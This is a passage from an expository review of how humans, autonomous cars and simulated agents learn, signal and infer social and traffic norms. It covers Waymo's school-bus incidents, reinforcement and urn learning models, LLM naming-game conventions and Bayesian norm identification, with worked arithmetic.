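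The same procedure could also resolve the Brazilian deadlock. With three cars that can each go or stop, it would have eight norms to try, three of which let exactly one car move.

The format is simple partly because it leaves things out. It has no separate place for exceptions, so an exception for ambulances would have to go into the precondition. Somebody also has to define what counts as a conflict before the program can detect one. The simulated cars always obey the norms they hold, so a car that has a norm is certain to be enacting it.

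### Following norms without storing them

An agent can behave acceptably without storing any norms. It can learn by trial and error, losing points for violations, or watch others and infer the rewards they seem to be pursuing. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little call this the implicit approach and argue for storing explicit norms instead.

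Their main argument is that explicit norms let an agent explain its actions by pointing to the norm it acted on. An agent without them has only learned which actions to prefer, and it cannot represent a conflict between two norms. If an officer waved it through a red light, it might do the right thing, but it could not give the officer's authority as the reason.

Scheutz and Little built a learner that extracts norms by watching shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If every shopper it saw in a given position did the same thing, it treats that action as obligatory. If they did different things, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It forbids all other actions. On the way to the shopping baskets, it found a single obligatory action in 278 of 349 positions, so it had little left to learn. It reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary trial-and-error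 learner took about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. In a longer task that included shopping and paying, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations in one early attempt.

The comparison makes the new learner look somewhat better than it is. The shopper it watched on the way to the baskets had itself learned by trial and error, losing points whenever a hand-written monitor detected a violation. Somebody had therefore already written the norms down, and the demonstrator had already made the mistakes. Scheutz and Little also acknowledge that some of the "obligations" may just be the best moves. For example, a shopper has no duty to take the shortest route to the baskets.

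Forbidding whatever nobody has done is also risky outside a predictable simulation. In Sulc's experiment, the lookup table did this and wrongly flagged 79% of lawful drivers. Scheutz and Little recognise a related problem. If chance puts their agent in a position it has never observed, it has no information about how to get out.

With the implicit approach, nobody has to specify how a phrase such as "do not steal" connects to particular movements. Alcaraz adds that learning also has an advantage in large and uncertain environments, where logical rules often work poorly, although it does not guarantee what the agent has learned. The case for a stored rule seems strong for red lights, because the law is already public and mistakes can kill. It is weaker for deciding how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist, which drivers judge by experience.

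### Dark lights and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has had well-documented trouble with two signals whose legal meaning is fairly clear.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and that the company suspended its service until the following evening. Lung and Carlson (2026) wrote in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the lack of traffic lights had confused the cars, which suggests that the cars had no association for a dark signal.

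According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), however, the cars did have a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked for confirmation before moving, and the outage caused a backlog of requests. If this is right, detection and association worked but the response failed. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, but in a larger fleet, enough cars can be waiting at once to block a city's junctions.

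The school-bus cases are harder to diagnose. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, records that on 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported Waymo's explanation that a software issue had contributed to cases in which cars slowed or stopped and then kept going. A car that slows for a bus has probably detected it. The software may then have lost track of the bus's signals or treated the duty to wait as over too soon, but the published facts do not show which step failed.

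Waymo updated the software by 17 November, but the incidents continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported in January that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the December recall.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives the US transport accident investigator's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

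The error here was in detection, and a person made it. The car had stopped and asked about the condition that determines whether it must wait. Once it had the wrong answer, the rule no longer required it to wait, so correcting the rule would not have helped.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the assistant replied. In *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, and that none of the incidents had involved a collision. Whether or not the comparison holds, a program that copied the vehicles around this bus would have learned to drive past it. The learning methods of Sulc and of Scheutz and Little can fail in this way because they assume that the drivers or shoppers they learn from obey the norms.

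In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. According to the regulator's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the November 2025 update. The regulator will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet found Waymo at fault.

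## Learning what a signal means through repeated interaction

Two agents can come to share a signal without anyone explaining it to them if they can tell when they have coordinated and tend to repeat what worked. Models of learning explain how people could arrive at a shared code this way without agreeing on it, which complements Lewis's account of why a code lasts once people have it.

### Learning from success

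Suppose a road worker stands at the mouth of a one-lane tunnel that is equally likely to be clear or blocked. She can see which it is, but an arriving driver can't. She can hold up a white board or a blue one, and he can go or wait. They succeed if he goes when the tunnel is clear or waits when it is blocked. At first, neither has any idea what the colours mean.

Imagine that they choose by drawing balls from urns. The worker has one urn for "clear" and one for "blocked", each holding a white ball and a blue ball. The driver has one urn for each colour of board, each holding a "go" ball and a "wait" ball. They put back whatever they draw. After a success, each of them adds another ball of the kind they drew, and after a failure they add nothing. Four rounds might go like this:

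| Round | Tunnel | Board | Driver | Result | Urns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | White | Waits | Success | "Blocked": 2 white, 1 blue. "White": 2 wait, 1 go |
| 2 | Clear | White | Waits | Failure | No change |
| 3 | Clear | Blue | Goes | Success | "Clear": 2 blue, 1 white. "Blue": 2 go, 1 wait |
| 4 | Blocked | White | Waits | Success | "Blocked": 3 white, 1 blue. "White": 3 wait, 1 go |

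At the start, the worker and driver succeed half the time. After round 3, the worker shows white for a blocked tunnel with probability 2/3, and the driver waits on white with probability 2/3, so both happen 4/9 of the time. They also succeed if she shows blue and he waits anyway, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Their total chance of success is therefore 5/9, or 56%, and it is the same for a clear tunnel.

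Round 4 raises their chance of success to 65% when the tunnel is blocked but lowers it to 53% when the tunnel is clear. The driver is now surer that white means "wait", but the worker still shows white a third of the time when the tunnel is clear. Their average chance of success has risen from 56% to 59%.

White came to mean "wait" here only because of the first draw. If the worker had drawn blue in round 1 and the driver had still waited, the same rule would have started to build the reverse code. The two codes are equally likely to emerge. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved in *Learning to signal* that, with two equally likely states, learners of this kind settle on one of the two codes with probability one.

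If one state is much more common than the other, the agents can fail to learn a signal. Suppose the tunnel is blocked only a tenth of the time. While the worker is still choosing colours at random, "go" succeeds nine times as often as "wait", so both of the driver's urns tend to fill up with "go" balls. A driver who always goes is right 90% of the time. The worker then gains nothing by using the colours consistently, because he ignores them, and he gains nothing by paying attention to them while she uses them at random. They may still learn to signal if chance links one colour to the blocked tunnel early enough. But the learning rule counts only successes, so a head-on crash has the same effect on the urns as a needless wait.

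With three states and three signals, learners can get stuck even if the states are equally likely. The worker might use two boards for one state and the third board for both of the others. The pair would then succeed two thirds of the time, and neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

Learning also slows as successes accumulate. The first success raises a probability from 1/2 to 2/3, but adding one ball to an urn of a thousand barely changes it. Early chance events therefore strongly influence which code the agents adopt, and a long-established code is hard to change.

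### Learning in a population

Replicator dynamics describe a similar process in a population. Each agent has a fixed way of reading the signal, and readings that earn more than average spread, perhaps because people copy others who are doing well. If x is the share of the population with a particular reading, f is the average payoff of that reading and f̄ is the average payoff of everyone, the share changes at the rate

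dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

In the traffic light example, drivers who follow the light and drivers who do the opposite each average 2.5 against their own kind and 1.5 against the other. If a share x of drivers follow the light, followers average 1.5 + x and the rest average 2.5 − x. When 60% follow it, followers get 2.1, the others get 1.9 and the population averages 2.02. The followers' share then grows at a rate equal to that share times their lead over the population average, which is 0.6 × 0.08, or 0.048. If only 40% followed the light, their share would initially shrink at the same rate and keep shrinking until nobody followed it.

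The tipping point remains at one half even if the light gives followers an advantage by sometimes showing red to both roads. If it does this a fifth of the time, drivers who do the opposite average 2 whoever they meet. Followers average 1.4 + 1.2x, where x is the share of followers, so they do better only if they are the majority. A population that starts with a small majority for the worse reading will therefore settle on it, unless something outside the model prevents this.

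These equations assume that any two agents are equally likely to meet. Puelma Touzel notes that one can drop this assumption by specifying who meets whom in a finite population, but then one usually has to find the results numerically. The assumption fits road users poorly, because they mostly meet people from the same area. Neighbouring towns could settle on different readings of the same signal, and the problem would appear only when someone drove from one town to the other.

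### Cars that learn who goes first

The simulated cars in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* learned to share an intersection without a traffic light. Each car could see the three grid cells to its left, ahead and to its right. The signal was another car's position and direction of travel, and the cars had to learn whether to go or stop when they saw it.

Going while the other car stopped earned 5, and a collision cost each car 6. Stopping cost more the longer a car had already waited, up to a maximum of 6. After each conflict, a car updated the value of the action it had taken:

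new value = 0.8 × old value + 0.2 × payoff

If a car initially valued going at 0 and then collided, that value would fall to −1.2. If it then got through safely, the value would rise to 0.04. Cars mostly chose actions at random at first, and did so less as a situation became familiar. They passed on their experience to newcomers travelling in the same direction, so the learning lasted after individual cars left.

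With equal traffic on both roads, north–south cars learned to go and east–west cars learned to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs. In the other 492, they learned the reverse. This split is consistent with chance, as expected when neither convention has an advantage.

When the north–south road carried 30% more cars, the east–west cars learned to stop, which keeps the average delay lower than making the busier road wait. The simulation took about 25,000 time steps to settle. The experimenters later switched the heavier traffic to the other road, and the cars reversed their convention in about 6,000 steps. The paper attributes the faster change to the norms that the cars had already developed. The updating rule probably helped too, because an old value keeps only about 11% of its weight after ten updates, whereas balls in an urn stay there permanently.

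The paper also added a concern for fairness, which it calls guilt. Once the convention had settled, a north–south car became less inclined to go if the other car had lost much more by waiting than it had. These cars gradually learned to give way in such cases, although nobody had written this exception as a rule. The number of cars with the longest delay, six time steps, fell from 650 to 425.

Average travel time was about 19% lower than with simulated traffic lights that responded to arriving cars. But the cars learned by colliding, and the number of collisions fell sharply only after about 20,000 time steps. The payoffs also make a long enough wait as bad as a crash. The experiment is good evidence that a right-of-way convention can arise without a designer, but a city could not let real cars learn one this way.

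### Learning to use an arbitrary signal

In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) tested whether agents could learn to use a signal that had nothing to do with their problem. Up to 64 simulated fishers shared a stock of fish. Each saw only its own past actions and rewards, not the stock or the other fishers. The experimenters then showed all of them the same repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers, which worked much like a calendar.

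Their model of the fishery shows why taking turns could help. The fishers catch a share of the stock equal to their total effort divided by twice the level at which an unfished stock would settle. If a stock of x fish remains after the catch, it grows to

x · e^(r(1 − x/S))

where r is the growth rate and S is the unfished level. Suppose r is 1, S is 40 units, and 64 boats each fish with an effort of 1. They catch 80% of the stock every season. The stock falls from 40 to about 18, then 9, then 5, and keeps falling. If half the boats fish in odd seasons and the other half in even ones, they catch 40% each season. The stock then settles at about 33 units and gives a steady catch of 13.

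The boats would do equally well if all of them fished every season at half effort, and Danassis and colleagues accept that their agents could in principle learn a sustainable strategy without the signal. The signal makes this easier by linking the decisions of agents that learn separately. With it, the agents can take turns, vary their effort with the number they see, or leave the stock alone for a while.

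Adding the signal raised the fishers' total earnings by 258% on average, and by 3,306% in the most extreme case. The range of conditions in which the fishery survived grew by 46% on average. Where fish were scarce, agents also settled on a strategy 13% faster. The 3,306% gain is probably due more to how badly some groups did without the signal than to how well they did with it. Danassis and colleagues did not tell the agents what any number meant or change their rewards, so any meaning the numbers had must have come from learning.

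### A signal from a machine that is still learning

In the fishery, the signal never changed. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder case, in which a machine was learning when to signal while a person was learning how to respond.

The person stood in a virtual forest clearing in winter. He collected heat by standing in a sunbeam and needed about 27 seconds there to earn a point. A cold wind blew for four seconds roughly every 20 seconds, and he would lose his unbanked heat if he was in the open when it blew, so he had to leave the sunbeam before the wind and come back afterward. Distracting sounds made it harder to count the seconds.

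The machine learned to predict the wind from scratch in each five-minute trial. When its prediction passed a threshold, it made the controller in the participant's right hand vibrate. The experimenters had fixed this rule, but the predictions changed as the machine learned. They call this arrangement Pavlovian signalling. The participant could treat the vibration as an order to move or as information about the wind.

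The participant completed 90 trials, some alone and some with one of two machines that represented time differently. One divided time into coarse intervals near the expected gust and learned quickly. When the wind was regular, it gave useful warnings after the second gust. The other used finer intervals and could eventually predict more accurately, but it needed six or seven gusts to become useful. The participant nearly always waited for the faster machine's vibration before he left the sunbeam. With the slower machine, he often relied on his own count and left earlier.

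People may therefore rely more on a machine that is right early on than on one that becomes more accurate later. But the result depended on the partner. When a simple learning program replaced the participant in a simplified version of the task, it did as well or better with the finer intervals.

The participant also used the signal in ways its designers had not planned. Sometimes he stopped counting and let his mind wander until the vibration came, and at other times he kept counting and used the vibration to check himself. Once he had learned how long the wind usually took to arrive after the signal, he sometimes stayed in the sunbeam to finish collecting a point, much as drivers speed up at an amber light. Pilarski and colleagues recorded 14 points collected between a signal and the wind, 13 of them with the faster learner.

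The vibration had come to mean "the wind will be here in a few seconds" to him instead of "leave now". He understood the signal but did not move every time it came, so an observer who expected him to would have been wrong.

Pandemic restrictions prevented the team from recruiting anyone else, so the participant was a co-author who knew how the machines worked. His total score did not differ significantly between working alone and working with either machine, although the regular wind caught him less often when he had help. The study gives a detailed account of how one expert's use of a signal changed, but it can't show how common such changes are.

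### When a cue triggers the action directly

With enough practice, people stop at a red light without working out what to do. A theory of how this happens uses the term "deontic cues", which is also Schumann and colleagues' term for traffic lights. The theory belongs to active inference, an approach in neuroscience. According to active inference, agents choose actions by predicting what they would observe afterwards, and they favour actions that reduce their uncertainty and lead to outcomes they prefer.

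Planning this way at every junction would be slow, especially if a driver also had to consider what other drivers expected of her. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2019), in *Regimes of Expectations*, argue that a deontic cue saves her the work because she has learned to connect it directly to an action. They write the connection as

ln P(π | o) = ln P(o | π) + ln P(π)

Here π is a course of action and o is the cue. The last term comes from planning, and the term before it reflects how strongly the cue is associated with the action. The equation leaves out a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a driver reaches a red light at 4 a.m. on an empty road, and planning alone gives odds of four to one in favour of going. If red is 40 times as likely to accompany stopping as going, the odds become ten to one in favour of stopping, a probability of about 91%.

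The theory also describes how cues become reliable. The probability that an environment generates a cue is that cue's count divided by the total count, as when drawing balls from an urn. People's actions add to the counts. Suppose drivers have stopped at nine of ten red lights in one town and 900 of 1,000 in another. If ten more drivers run the light in each, the share who stopped falls to 45% in the first town but only to 89% in the second. Constant and colleagues add that the person who sees a cue must not be able to change it at will. If a pedestrian could turn the light green whenever she wanted to cross, a red light would have little influence on her.

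Constant, Clark and Friston (2021), in *Representation Wars*, argue that an agent can act on a deontic cue without forming any belief about the state of the world behind it. They compare this to skilled athletes, who often can't say how they decided on a move. In terms of norm-enactment inference, the agent notices a signal and acts on it without weighing the candidate norms. Saving that effort is sensible at a junction where the answer is nearly always the same.

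An agent acting from habit also skips the step at which she might notice that the answer has changed. A British driver in France may look the wrong way before pulling out because she still follows the habit that protects her at home. Critics of habit-based accounts object that an agent must first judge whether a habit suits the situation, which requires the kind of detailed model that the habit was supposed to make unnecessary. Constant, Clark and Friston reply that the habit runs until something surprising happens, and that large unresolved errors then trigger slower, more deliberate processes.

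Their reply is plausible for table tennis, one of their examples, where a surprise loses the player a point, but at a junction the first surprise may be a car two metres away. The objection is therefore stronger for road users than for athletes, and a driver who knows that the setting has changed would be wise to slow down before anything surprises her. The theory is a formal argument, and neither paper tests it by measuring how drivers respond when the rules change.

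*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) explains the same habits differently. It models a person as something like a language model that completes patterns, in effect by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" On this account, experience gradually builds implicit norms into long-term memory, where they work automatically. People hold explicit norms, such as laws, in mind while they reason and can use them to correct a habit, as a driver does when she repeats "keep left" to herself at each roundabout.

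### Conventions among language models

If people resemble language models in this way, groups of language models might also develop conventions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested this with a naming game. They randomly paired agents within groups of 24 to 200. Both agents in a pair picked a name from the same list, gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and then saw each other's choice. Each agent could remember only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

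Whole groups nevertheless settled on a single name with each of the four models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all of which newer models have since replaced. As in the intersection simulation, pairs of agents, each pursuing its own reward, produced a convention that covered everyone.

However, some names became the convention more often than others even when individual agents showed no preference between them at the start, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed which name a group would favour. A small minority of agents that always used a different name could also overturn an established convention if there were enough of them.

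The agents only had to choose the same name. A name did not stand for a state of the tunnel or call for a particular response, so the experiment shows that language models can develop a shared convention but not that they can develop a shared code. It also does not show how agents from two groups with different conventions would coordinate when they first met.

### The same red light in different places

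People in different countries can learn to expect different things from the same signal. Constant, Clark and Friston remark in passing, without giving data, that people in Canada can trust a traffic light to show what others will do, but people in France perhaps cannot. In *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé and colleagues (2017) observed pedestrians at traffic lights in Strasbourg and Nagoya. About 42% of the crossings they recorded in Strasbourg were on red, compared with about 2% in Nagoya.

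A red signal tells pedestrians to wait in both Nagoya and Strasbourg, and presumably almost everyone who crossed knew that. But the signal is much better evidence of what a pedestrian will do in Nagoya than in Strasbourg. A driver who had learned in Nagoya would have good reason to trust a green light when someone was standing at the kerb, and would need to become more cautious in Strasbourg.

The comparison does not show that learned expectations cause the difference. Enforcement, traffic and road width can all affect how tempting it is to cross, and one city may not represent its country. But a driver does not need to know the cause to learn from the pattern. After a few weeks of watching people step out on red, she will probably start easing off the accelerator when she sees someone waiting.

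## Inferring an unstated norm from conduct and sanctions

The pedestrians in Strasbourg and Nagoya faced a signal whose official meaning anyone can look up. But many norms aren't written on any sign or in any statute, so a newcomer has to infer them from what people do and what they object to.

### Three detours

Suppose a visitor comes to a town square with a large painted rectangle in the middle. The shortest way across the square runs through the rectangle, and no notice explains it. The candidate norm N is "keep out of the marked zone", and the alternative is that people walk where they like. If D is what the visitor observes, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of the norm:

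P(N | D) = P(D | N) P(N) / [P(D | N) P(N) + P(D | no N) P(no N)]

Her prior probability that the norm exists is 0.2. She thinks people would detour around the zone with probability 0.9 if the norm existed and 0.2 if it didn't. After she sees one person detour, her probability that the norm exists rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.16), or about 0.53.

Odds make repeated updating easier. The odds are the probability of the norm divided by the probability of no norm, so they start at 0.25. Each detour multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Two detours raise the probability to about 0.84 and three raise it to about 0.96. Someone who walks straight through multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8, or one eighth, which would bring the probability back down to 0.74. (The same arithmetic works for a car slowing near a crossing, with braking in place of detours.)

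Even if the visitor is 96% confident that the norm exists, he should be less confident that the next walker will detour, because some people break existing norms. The probability of a detour is 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.2, or about 0.87.

A detour is informative because it costs something. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, assume that agents choose each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's expected value, including any cost of breaking a norm. The visitor's figures fit this rule if the detour costs 1.4 units and breaking the norm costs 3.6. Changing only the cost of the detour gives:

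| Cost of detour | Share who detour without the norm | Share who detour with it | Probability of the norm after one detour | Probability of the norm after one person walks through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1.4 | 20% | 90% | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 5% | 64% | 0.77 | 0.09 |

If the detour takes no extra effort, people will often take it for no particular reason, so taking it is weak evidence of a norm. Walking through the zone is then strong evidence against one, since complying would have taken no extra effort. When the detour is long, the visitor learns more from each person who takes it and less from each person who doesn't.

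The visitor also treated each detour as separate evidence, which is reasonable only if the walkers are different people. Suppose that without the norm, one person in five dislikes walking on paint and always detours, and that with it, nine in ten always detour. Seeing the same man detour three times then gives her no more evidence than seeing him do it once, and the probability stays at 0.53. If three different people detour, each would have to dislike walking on paint if there were no norm, whereas a single norm would explain all three detours. She can therefore pool their detours only if any norm that exists applies to all of them.

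### How people separate norms from desires

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They showed 200 American participants two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray return station and leaves the tray on the table. Casey, who is watching, can ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up.

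Tan and Ong asked some participants to estimate the probabilities used in their models, such as how likely the norm was to exist, and how likely Bailey would be to return the tray if the norm existed but Bailey didn't want to. They used the average answers in the models. Other participants saw what the characters did and then judged how likely the norms and desires were, and Tan and Ong compared these judgements with the models' results.

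The models differed in how a norm affects behaviour. It might change what people want as well as what they do, change only what they do, or change what they do only by changing what they want. Tan and Ong also tried leaving out either norms or desires. The correlations with people's judgements were:

| | Returning trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norm affects desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
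| Norm affects actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norm affects actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong prefer the first model, which had the highest average, 0.939. But the next model averaged 0.931, and in the tray story the first model did no better than the one without norms. The participants' direct judgements support the first model better than these averages do. Participants thought that people were more likely to want to return a tray if the norm existed, and that the norm made returning it more likely whether or not the person wanted to.

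The pattern of the judgements is more convincing than the ranking of the models. Participants thought the norm less likely after someone broke it, then more likely again if a bystander objected. They were combining evidence from two people in different roles, which makes sense only if the same norm applies to both. However, many participants were already sure of these norms before they saw anyone act, which made it hard to measure how much they learned from compliance. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the test in a setting where people have no idea what the norms are.

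### Software that infers rules by watching

Oldenburg and Tan gave software agents the task of inferring unstated norms. Their framework, the norm-augmented Markov game, adds a set of possible norms to an ordinary Markov game, in which several agents act in a shared world, their actions change its state, and each collects rewards. Each norm classifies an agent's behaviour so far as compliant or not. Every agent assigns a probability to each norm and loses reward for breaking norms it believes in. If the loss for breaking a norm is 10 and the agent's probability for that norm is 0.53, the expected loss is 5.3.

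A prohibition in this framework specifies some actions and an effect they must not have, such as moving onto a square that has apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the cleaner's role must clean it within 20 steps.

The learner considered 68 candidate norms. These can combine into about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, too many to check, so it updated its belief in each norm separately, as if no other norm existed. It also assumed that the other agents already knew the norms for certain, so it did not have to work out what each of them believed, which is the regress that troubled Lewis's readers.

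Oldenburg and Tan ran four experiments with agents in a simulated orchard, where apples grew back more slowly as the river became dirtier. Each condition had 13 runs.

In the first, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. Just by watching, it became confident of most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas learning norms by trial and error can take millions. It did worst on a farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase the cleaner, and the learner's confidence in that norm averaged only 0.4. In *NormGym*, by contrast, language-model agents' beliefs hardly improved after they saw others comply.

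The learner also accepted many norms that nobody held. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. These averages correspond to about four correct norms and nine wrong ones. The problem is a little smaller than this suggests, because some of the wrong norms overlapped with real ones and differed only in how dirty the river had to be. The learner updated each norm separately, so it could not account for one norm already explaining the evidence for another.

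The second experiment compared groups in which the experienced agents followed all five norms with groups in which they followed none. Total reward kept rising and few apple fields dried up in the groups with the norms, while the fields dried up quickly in the groups without them. Cleaning the river made more difference than limiting picking, which saved apples for later but left the agents with fewer to eat at the time.

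Oldenburg and Tan then gave the agents limited lifespans. When an agent died, a newcomer with a low prior for every norm took over its role. The prohibition on picking too many apples outlasted the original agents even when lifespans were only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when lifespans were 600 steps. Every agent complied with the prohibition, so a newcomer could learn it from five others. Only two agents had each role, so a new cleaner had just one other cleaner to watch. Agents also chose again every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, and often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

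In the last experiment, three learners started without any experienced agents to copy. They tried out possible norms, took each other's attempts as evidence, and ended up agreeing on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. This happened because each learner assumed that the others already knew the rules, and so mistook their guesses for knowledge.

### Comparing the route taken with the routes avoided

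Oren and Meneguzzi identify norms by recognising plans. Their observer watches an agent's actions, works out its goal, and generates the other plans that would have achieved the same goal. Anything that agents always do to reach a goal may be obligatory, and anything they could have done but never do may be forbidden. For example, if travellers from Aberdeen to Paris never change planes in London, although the route exists, there may be a norm against changing there.

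The observer has to see whole journeys and know which alternatives were available, but it doesn't need to see a violation or a punishment. In the basic version, a single violation rules out a norm permanently. An extended version keeps a norm if the ratio of cases for it to cases against it is above a threshold. If nine people walked around the painted zone and one walked through, the extended version would keep the norm at a threshold of five.

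This counting method gives a detour that takes no extra effort the same weight as one that takes a lot. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in effort can lead to inferring norms that don't exist, and that agents may follow the same route because they have no other or it is simply better.

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) uses both plans and sanctions to update the odds of each norm, compared with there being no norms. Methods that learn only from sanctions have little evidence when nearly everyone complies, and methods that learn only from compliance have trouble when violations are common. The calculation includes the chance that someone notices a violation, the chance that an observer who notices it objects, and a small chance that people punish each other for unrelated reasons.

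Suppose others in the square notice half of all violations and tell off the walker in 40% of those cases, while 1% of walkers get shouted at for some other reason. A violation then brings a telling-off about 21% of the time if the norm exists, and 1% of the time if it doesn't. If the visitor whose estimate had dropped to 0.74 heard the walker being told off, she would raise it to 0.98. If nobody reacted, her estimate would fall only to about 0.7, because most violations go unpunished even when the norm exists.

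In simulations, Cranefield and colleagues' agents could comply with norms after relatively few observations, and the method did better than earlier ones. But the method needs a list of candidate norms in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* removed this requirement in 2021 by generating candidates from a grammar and searching among them at random, favouring those that fit the evidence. In a simulated task where a robot arm sorted coloured blocks into zones, the search found the norm the robot was following. The grammar also gives longer rules a lower prior probability, so a rule with a pointless exception ranks below the same rule without it.

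### Learning from who gets punished

An observer can learn which behaviour gets punished even without being able to reconstruct anyone's plans. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group will disapprove of another agent's behaviour.

The classifier learned from records of sanctioning opportunities, which are moments when one agent could punish another. Each record included what the potential punisher could see and whether it punished. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to driving. A driver can honk whenever another driver is within earshot, and not honking counts as approval. A learner therefore needs to see when people don't object as well as when they do.

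An agent inferring a norm also needs to know which events are sanctions. Drivers honk to warn as well as to complain, and Vinitsky and colleagues note that it isn't always clear which they mean. Their simulated agents didn't have to make this distinction in the records, because every punishment with a "zapping" beam counted as disapproval, even when the agent using it was just competing for food.

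Each agent received a small internal reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else. The agents played two games. In one, berries grew faster if most were the same colour, but half the agents preferred red and half green. In the other, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and earned more on average than groups without it, even after subtracting what they lost by being punished. They didn't punish less overall, so the gain must have come from whom they punished and when.

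Some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and to punish those who planted nothing, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved, and the pattern became self-reinforcing.

Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than agents that shared all their records. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a shared database of honks and complaints could help automated cars adapt to driving customs in different cities. Such a database would need careful maintenance. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training, the groups' earnings rose early and then fell. This may be because once punishment had stopped a behaviour, the classifiers no longer received examples of it and stopped classifying it as forbidden.

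The classifier used a single image for each case. This was enough because agents changed colour according to the work they had just done. It would not be enough for a rule such as "first come, first go", since a single image of two waiting cars doesn't show which arrived first.

A sanction shows that a group enforces a rule, but the rule may not be useful. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied agents that gathered berries, including one poisonous kind. The poison took effect 100 steps later, so agents struggled to learn what had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when others punished them for eating it. They did better still when eating a harmless berry was also punishable, because the extra rule gave them more practice at enforcement. A newcomer to this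 group would see the same punishment for both berries and couldn't tell from it which one was poisonous.

### When shared conduct is not a shared norm

A regularity in behaviour can have nothing to do with a norm. *Social norms as an interactive process* (Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt, 2024) gives the example of drinking more water in hot weather. Oldenburg and Tan's learner mistook such a regularity for a norm. The experienced agents cleaned the river so regularly that it never became very dirty. The learner therefore never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% polluted, and concluded that moving was forbidden above that level.

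Young children may also be quick to see norms. Tan and Ong cite a 2016 study by Schmidt and colleagues in which three-year-olds inferred a social norm from a single action. Treating a habit as a norm does little harm while the habit lasts. Suppose people walk around the painted zone only because a market stall used to stand there. The visitor will predict their movements correctly for a while, but she will be wrong to expect anyone to object if she walks through the zone, or new residents to learn to avoid it.

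Desires that everyone shares are harder to rule out. In Tan and Ong's models, a norm differs from a desire mainly in that it applies to everyone, so a desire common to all the walkers looks just like a norm. Suppose the paint might be slippery, and only the locals would know. The visitor gives the norm a prior of 0.2, slippery paint 0.1 and neither 0.7, and she expects people to detour with probability 0.9 under either explanation. After three detours, the norm has a probability of only 0.65, and slippery paint has 0.33. More detours will never raise the norm's probability above two thirds, because they support both explanations equally.

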